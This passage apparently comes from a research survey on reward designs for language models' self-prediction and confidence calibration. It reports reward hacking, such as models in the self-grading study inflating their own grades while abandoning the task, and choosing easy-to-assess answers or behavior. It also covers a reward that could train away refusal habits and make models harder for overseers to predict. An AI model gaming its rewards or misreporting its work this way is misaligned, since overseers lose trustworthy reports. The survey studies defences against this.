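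Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score, though they calculated that the division distorts the comparison in a similar way with the Brier score. Their setting also differs from self-assessment, where some responses to the same question can be right and others wrong, so it isn't known how strong the effect would be there. Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues, so it can't explain their results. But someone who repeated their experiments with standard GRPO might get more overconfident models.

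### Paying a model its own grade

All the rewards so far compare the stated confidence with an outcome that someone else checks. If the reward is instead the grade the model gives itself, the best strategy is to claim a perfect grade whatever the quality of the answer.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that determines the reward instead of doing the task. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarize news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting compared three conditions, each with 500 rounds of training:

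- **Control.** The model answers, and an external measure of quality determines the reward.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its own answer, but the reward ignores the grade and still comes from the external measure.
- **Selfgrade.** The model grades its own answer, and the grade is the reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama mostly abandoned the task of writing summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured quality was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

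Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average measured quality. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. The Honest figure shows that much of the gap doesn't depend on rewarding the model for its grades. Some of the gap may not be overconfidence, because the quality measure, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence that the reward caused inflation, although worse summaries in the Selfgrade condition may account for part of it.

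Inflation was smaller on tasks with clear answers. It was about 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition, and close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic in the Honest condition. Mistral inflated its grades while still getting about 75% of the arithmetic right. The experiments used only two small models on simple tasks, but the incentive to inflate doesn't depend on model size.

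The Honest condition removes the reward for inflated self-ratings but doesn't penalize them, so nothing corrects a model that was already overconfident. A proper scoring rule with an outside check adds that penalty.

| Reward | States 20% | States 100% | Change from inflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own grade | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| Correctness, with the grade ignored | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
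| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.64 |

In the last row, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the outcome, so raising it only moves it further from the model's true chance of success.

If a reward directly favors a higher self-assigned grade, a model can still gain by exaggerating, even when the reward also includes an outside check. Suppose the reward is the stated grade q minus k times the Brier score, and p is the model's chance of success. The best report is then p + 1/(2k), capped at 100%. Below that cap, the model does best by overstating its chance by 50 percentage points when k = 1 and by 10 when k = 5. A larger k shrinks the exaggeration, but eliminating it requires removing the direct reward for a higher grade.

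## Reward designs that separate the prediction from the behavior

A self-prediction can change a model's behavior in three ways. The model may read the prediction before it acts, training on predictions may alter weights that also produce the behavior, or a reward may reinforce actions that match the prediction. Most reward designs block only one or two of these, so developers may need to combine several designs.

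### Scoring against a fixed record

A developer can record a model's behavior before training and score every prediction against that record. Because the model can't change the recorded behavior, it can't raise its score by becoming easier to predict, or by reading a prediction and acting on it. Binder and colleagues trained models this way, as did *Strangers to Themselves*.

Training can still change the behavior through the shared weights. *Strangers to Themselves* calls this a fixed-point problem, because one round of training teaches a model about its earlier behavior. Suppose a model picks the cautious option 40% of the time, and learning to state that rate raises the actual rate to 58%. Its prediction of 40% matches the earlier record but is 18 percentage points too low for the trained model.

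That is enough to learn about the original model, but a developer who plans to release the trained copy has to measure its behavior again.

### Repeating the measurement

After measuring again, the developer can train on the new rate and repeat the process. Suppose each round starts from the original model, and training it to state a rate b always results in an actual rate of 0.5 + 0.2b.

| Round | Rate the model learns to state | Actual rate after training | Error |
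|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.616 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.616 | 0.6232 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 0.6232 | 0.62464 | 0.00144 |

The error shrinks by a factor of five each round, and both rates approach 0.625, the fixed point. Repetition makes the report accurate but doesn't undo the drift. The final model picks the cautious option 62.5% of the time instead of 40%.

The rounds converge from any starting point if changing the stated rate always changes the actual rate by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the stated rate. Here the fraction is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this condition also guarantees that there is only one fixed point.

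Without it, the result can depend on the starting point. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the actual probability they produce. Near 60%, however, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the actual probability by about 1.2 points. A forecaster that starts at 59% and keeps updating to the actual probability will therefore move down to 10%, while one that starts at 61% will move up to 90%. Neither ends up at its final forecast because that forecast scores better, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider a safety advantage.

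The rounds can also overshoot if training pushes the behavior away from the stated rate. Suppose a stated rate of b produces an actual rate of 1.1 − 1.2b, so the fixed point is 0.5. If the developer sets the stated rate to the newly measured one each round, it goes from 0.6 to 0.38 and then to 0.644, getting further from 0.5 each time. If the developer moves it only halfway to the newly measured rate, it goes from 0.6 to 0.49 and then to 0.501.

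These results assume that the same rule connects the stated and actual rates in every round, and that the developer measures the actual rate without error. *Strangers to Themselves* used a single round of finetuning, so it doesn't show whether language models would converge.

### Rewarding only the prediction

Another approach is to score predictions against current behavior but use the score to adjust only the predictions. Treutlein and Hudson (2023) analyze a mathematical version of this in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust a model. Treutlein and Hudson apply it to the outcome's probability, so training ignores the prediction's effect on the outcome.

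Let q be the stated probability, f(q) the actual probability once the prediction has had its effect, and G(q) the best expected score for an event of probability q. When q increases, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q).

The first term is the gain from predicting more accurately, and the second is the gain from shifting the event being predicted. The stop-gradient removes the second term, leaving the first, which is zero only at a fixed point.

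In the earlier example from Chan's model, the behavior has a probability of 0.7 without any influence from the prediction, and a quarter of any exaggeration comes true. For the Brier reward, the rate is 2(f(q) − q) + (2q − 1)f′(q). At a stated probability of 0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.1, so ordinary optimization raises the stated probability to 0.8. With the stop-gradient, it stays at 0.7.

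However, reinforcement learning usually brings the second term back, because it samples different predictions and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent, including those that scored well by influencing the behavior. Treutlein and Hudson warn that policy gradients, the standard method for this, therefore again favor the highest-scoring prediction over an honest one.

Applying the reward only to the text of the prediction doesn't prevent gaming if the model reads that prediction before acting. A model that follows any prediction it finds in the conversation will still learn to predict 100%, because that prediction always comes true.

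A developer can keep a model's prediction from influencing its behavior by asking for the prediction in a separate conversation, as Kim and colleagues did, or after the model has acted. The developer can also draw two predictions independently, let the model read one, and score the other, so that the scored prediction can't influence the outcome. This resembles decoupled approval, which draws the action a model takes separately from the action a supervisor judges. Treutlein and Hudson relate decoupled approval to stop-gradients.

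Developers can also undo the separation when they choose among models. If they train ten versions and keep the one with the best self-prediction score, they favor predictable behavior even though training never rewarded it. Treutlein and Hudson make a similar point about automated searches for the best training settings.

The shared weights are also still a problem, because training the predictions can change the behavior by accident. The reward doesn't favor this change, but it doesn't reverse it either. Once the prediction and the behavior match, the reward stops correcting the prediction, even if they match because the behavior changed.

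### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of separation on self-assessment. In its method, DCPO, a model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the text before the marker, and the reward for confidence adjusts only the text after it.

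Confidence reward hacking should then no longer increase the reward, because the answer is not rewarded for being easy to assess. In principle, the developer could use the log score for confidence without limiting its penalty.

The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
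| Correctness and confidence combined (RLCR) | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO is only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, so its main advantage is its accuracy, which is 4.3 points higher. The model trained only for correctness also reached 60.4% accuracy when it didn't have to state a confidence. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from having to state a confidence at all, and DCPO avoided that loss.

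Ma and colleagues also suggest why a combined reward can hurt accuracy. Suppose a model is overconfident, but the responses it is most confident in are right more often than the others. Training can lower its average confidence by making those responses rarer, but this also lowers its accuracy. They prove that under these conditions, the adjustments that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

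They write that the separation stops each reward from interfering with the other's objective, but their tests suggest that some interference remains. When they trained the confidence off-policy, meaning on responses that didn't come from the current version of the model, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%. In another test, they changed only the target for the confidence, and accuracy fell to 58.7%. Since the confidence reward was never applied directly to the reasoning, these drops probably came through the shared weights, although ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the smaller drop.

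DCPO's confidence reward also isn't a proper scoring rule, although Ma and colleagues assume one in their proof that honest confidence is optimal. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. If the target were just whether the answer is right, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%.

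The actual target softens this by combining the answer's own result with the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. If both count equally and 70% of the responses are right, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, and the best report is 85%. Squaring the distance would make 70% the best report. DCPO's calibration was good in practice, but the reward doesn't guarantee that.

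### A separate reporter

Developers can avoid the problem of shared weights by training a second model to make the reports. This leaves the first model's behavior unchanged unless that model reads the reports or the developer rewards it for matching them.

The information a separate reporter receives limits how accurate it can be. Ma and colleagues tested a small classifier that estimated confidence from statistics about the probabilities of the generated text. The answering model kept its accuracy of 60.4%, but the classifier had a calibration error of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575, barely better than chance. Damani and colleagues used a full language model that read the answers as their classifier, and on mathematics it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than RLCR did.

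Another model may predict a model's general tendencies at least as well as the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models saw their own measured behavior under some conditions and predicted it under others. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the same records and knew which model they described, reached 0.28. A developer with such records could therefore have another model make the predictions instead of training the first one to describe itself.

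The case for using a separate predictor is weaker for single responses, where Binder and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than a second model did. To keep this advantage, a developer could freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra weights that is active only while the model makes a report. Ordinary behavior would stay the same. However, the reports would describe the model without the extra weights, so the developer would have to keep them off whenever the model acts.

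### Penalizing changes in behavior

If the weights have to be shared, the developer can penalize changes in the model's ordinary behavior. The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the original probabilities, which Karvonen and colleagues used. For a choice between two options, it is

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)),

where p is the original probability of one option and s is the new one.

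A penalty limits the incentive for predictable behavior but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model originally picks the cautious option 70% of the time, always reports its current rate honestly, and receives the Brier reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence.

| Weight of the penalty | Rate that earns the most reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 71% |

A small shift always increases the total reward, because the penalty grows with the square of the shift while the gain grows in direct proportion to it. The developer can combine the penalty with a fixed record, so that shifting no longer earns extra reward and the penalty only has to limit accidental drift.

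The penalty should apply to ordinary prompts, not to the reports. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that adding a regularization term to a scoring rule makes it improper. For instance, penalizing reports that differ from the model's original answers would discourage the model from correcting false ones. However, a penalty on ordinary prompts protects only behavior similar to what those prompts test.

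### Paying for what an outside predictor misses

Researchers can evaluate a model's self-knowledge by subtracting an outside predictor's accuracy from the model's accuracy in predicting its own behavior. They could also use this difference as a reward. The model would then get no reward for predictions that any observer could make.

This does remove the preference for predictable behavior, but it adds a preference for unusual behavior. Suppose an outside predictor states a probability c, and the model behaves that way with probability s and says so honestly. The model's expected Brier reward is −s(1 − s), and the outside predictor's is −(c − s)² − s(1 − s). The difference is

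(s − c)².

The table shows what this means if other models refuse a dangerous request 90% of the time and the outside predictor therefore states 0.9.

| Model's actual and stated refusal rate | Brier reward | Brier reward minus the outside predictor's |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.81 |

The model now gets the most reward by never refusing. If this reward influences the model's behavior, it could train away the safe habits the model shares with other models.

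The developer could keep retraining the outside predictor on the model's latest behavior, so that a simple odd habit would soon stop earning reward. But the model could still earn reward from habits that are hard to learn from examples, such as a complicated rule for when to refuse. These habits would make the model harder for its overseers to predict, though it could still predict itself.

Scoring against a fixed record prevents all this, but it also makes the subtraction pointless. The model then can't affect the outside predictor's score on any question, so subtracting that score doesn't change which report earns the most. The developer can instead choose questions that the outside predictor answers badly.

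A model that adds information to the average of other models doesn't necessarily have self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* notes that a model can do this just by reading the test questions in a way that the others don't, so it treats the result as necessary but not sufficient evidence of self-knowledge.

### Scoring the error instead of the outcome

A Brier score combines the error in a forecast with the unpredictability of the event. Boeken and colleagues propose basing the reward only on the error, by estimating the distance between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it. The estimate has to be unbiased, meaning right on average.

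For a behavior that either happens or doesn't, two independent runs are enough. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the behavior happens in the first and second run, and 0 if it doesn't. If the model states q, the reward is

−(q − y₁)(q − y₂),

which averages −(q − f(q))².

| Stated rate | Actual rate | Average Brier reward | Average reward for the error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | −0.21 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.09 | 0 |
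| 90% | 70% | −0.25 | −0.04 |

All honest reports now receive the same reward, no matter how much the behavior varies. This design suits language models because a developer can run them many times on the same prompt, whereas a weather forecaster sees each day only once.

Comparing the prediction with the average of several runs has part of the same effect. With 16 runs, the average squared error still includes the unpredictability term, but at a sixteenth of its size with a single run.

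This reward doesn't determine whether training corrects the report or the behavior. In the last row, the model can earn the missing 0.04 by stating 70% or by picking the cautious option 90% of the time. If the reward also trains the behavior, it will pull the behavior toward the report, so the developer still has to apply the reward only to the prediction.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Several other designs come from work on oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answers as if nobody would read them. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes, a mechanism occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the design uses these occasions to make the oracle predict what happens when nobody reads the answer.

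If the reward counts only when the answer is erased, reading it can't raise the score. In the example from Chan's model, the best statement is then 0.7 again. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also introduces a variant in which the erasure happens only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users always see the answer.

A developer can easily do the same with a language model by asking for a prediction, discarding it, and running the task in a new conversation. The developer can do this every time, so they don't need to wait for rare erasures. The prediction can become inaccurate once someone shows it to the model, but users can still learn from it what to expect when they don't ask for one.

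When the same model makes the prediction and performs the task, the prediction can still influence its behavior after being erased, because the model may work out the same prediction again when it faces the task. Erasing the text also doesn't stop training from changing the weights that produce both the prediction and the behavior.

### Competing predictors

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies forecasters who advise a user on which action to take. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The user will take whichever looks better, and the forecaster receives a log score for the action taken. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes the first action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims the first action has only a 20% chance, the user takes the second and its expected score rises to −0.56, because the second action's result is easier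 to predict.

Hudson removes this incentive by making forecasters compete. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so a more predictable outcome raises its rivals' scores as much as its own. The user judges each action by the most favorable forecast it receives. If a second forecaster honestly gives the first action a 50% chance, the user takes that action despite the dishonest forecast, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.22 on average. Hudson proves that every equilibrium leads the user to the best action, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this.

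The experiments used small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the networks learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. In one version of the competition, each network competed against a copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two different predictions, which competed with each other. Predictions stayed honest in both versions. When a network had already learned to manipulate, the second version also removed that behavior faster than training without the incentive did.

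The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information. A model that predicts its own behavior may know more about it than its rival does, and it can change that behavior. If the rival predicts a rate of c and the model honestly reports a rate of s, the model earns (s − c)², as it would for beating an outside predictor. Competition against an outsider can therefore reward unusual behavior too.

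A copy that always makes the same prediction as the model avoids this, since the two scores cancel whatever the model does. But the copy has to stay up to date, because a model scored against an old copy can raise its reward by changing its behavior in ways the copy doesn't predict.

### Conditional forecasts

In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose restrictions that prevent them. If the forecast is for few cases, the government imposes no restrictions and many cases follow, so every forecast proves wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by predicting many cases without restrictions and few with them. Both predictions are correct whatever the government decides.

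This works if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the condition. Boeken and colleagues prove that if another path remains, some causal model with the same structure has no correct forecast. Even when correct forecasts exist, ordinary proper scoring rules can fail, because a forecaster may gain by influencing which condition occurs.

A model's confidence in an answer it has already written fits this pattern. The answer's text is the condition, and the stated confidence can't change whether that text is right. But the model also chose the answer, so it can pick one whose correctness is easy to predict, which is how confidence reward hacking works. One remedy Boeken and colleagues propose is to add a suitably scaled proper score to a reward for benefiting the user. RLCR similarly adds a proper score to a reward for correctness.

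Conditional forecasts help less when a model predicts its own choice. A developer can condition the forecast on a prompt that contains no prediction, which removes the effect of reading one. But conditioning on the model's decision doesn't help, because that decision is the choice being predicted. A forecast that the model will pick the cautious option if it decides to is always correct, so it gives the developer no information.

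### Audits

Chan considers penalizing forecasters when an audit shows that they misreported. Adding audits to the Brier reward reduces exaggeration but never eliminates it. If the average penalty is A/2 times the squared misreport, the best statement is

p + α(2p − 1)/(A + 2 − 4α),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and A is greater than 4α − 2. Here p is the probability without any influence, and α is the strength of the forecast's influence. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the best statement is 0.8 without audits, 0.71 when A is 9 and 0.701 when A is 99.

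Chan finds that paying the forecaster a fixed amount, minus only the audit penalty, is simpler and works better. The forecaster then gains nothing from influencing the event, and honesty is the best strategy. Chan acknowledges that the auditor needs a way to know the true probability, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Both problems are smaller for self-prediction. A developer can subtract the penalty from the reward and estimate the true probability by running the original model without a prediction. The audit then amounts to scoring predictions against a fixed record. If the developer audits the current model instead, the forecaster can change the true probability by changing its behavior, which Chan's analysis doesn't allow for.

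### How the designs compare

The table shows which effects each design blocks during training.

| Design | Reading the prediction | Changes through shared weights | Reward for matching behavior | Main cost or gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed record | Blocked | Open | Blocked | Describes the earlier model | Tested on language models |
| Repeated rounds | Blocked | Open, but the report catches up | Blocked | New measurements every round | Proved under a limit on the influence |
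| Reward only for the prediction | Blocked if the model acts first or never sees the prediction | Open | Blocked | Behavior can still drift | Tested on language models |
| Separate reporter | Blocked if the model never sees the report | Blocked | Blocked | May lack information the model has | Tested on language models |
| Penalty for changed behavior | Open | Reduced | Reduced | Protects only behavior like that tested | Used on language models |
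| Reward for beating an outside predictor | Open | Open | Open | Favors unusual behavior | Comparison used to evaluate language models, not to reward them |
| Scoring only the error | Open, but certainty earns no more | Open | Open, but certainty earns no more | Needs repeated runs | Proved |
| Forecasts that nobody reads | Blocked unless the model works out the forecast again | Open | Open | May be wrong once someone reads them | Proposed |
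| Competing predictors | No gain if information is equal | Open | No gain if information is equal | Favors unusual behavior if the model knows more | Proved and tested on small networks |
| Conditional forecasts | Blocked if the condition excludes predictions | Open | Open | No useful condition for the model's own choice | Proved |
| Fixed pay with audits | No gain | Open | Blocked if the audit uses a fixed record | Someone must measure the true rate | Proved |
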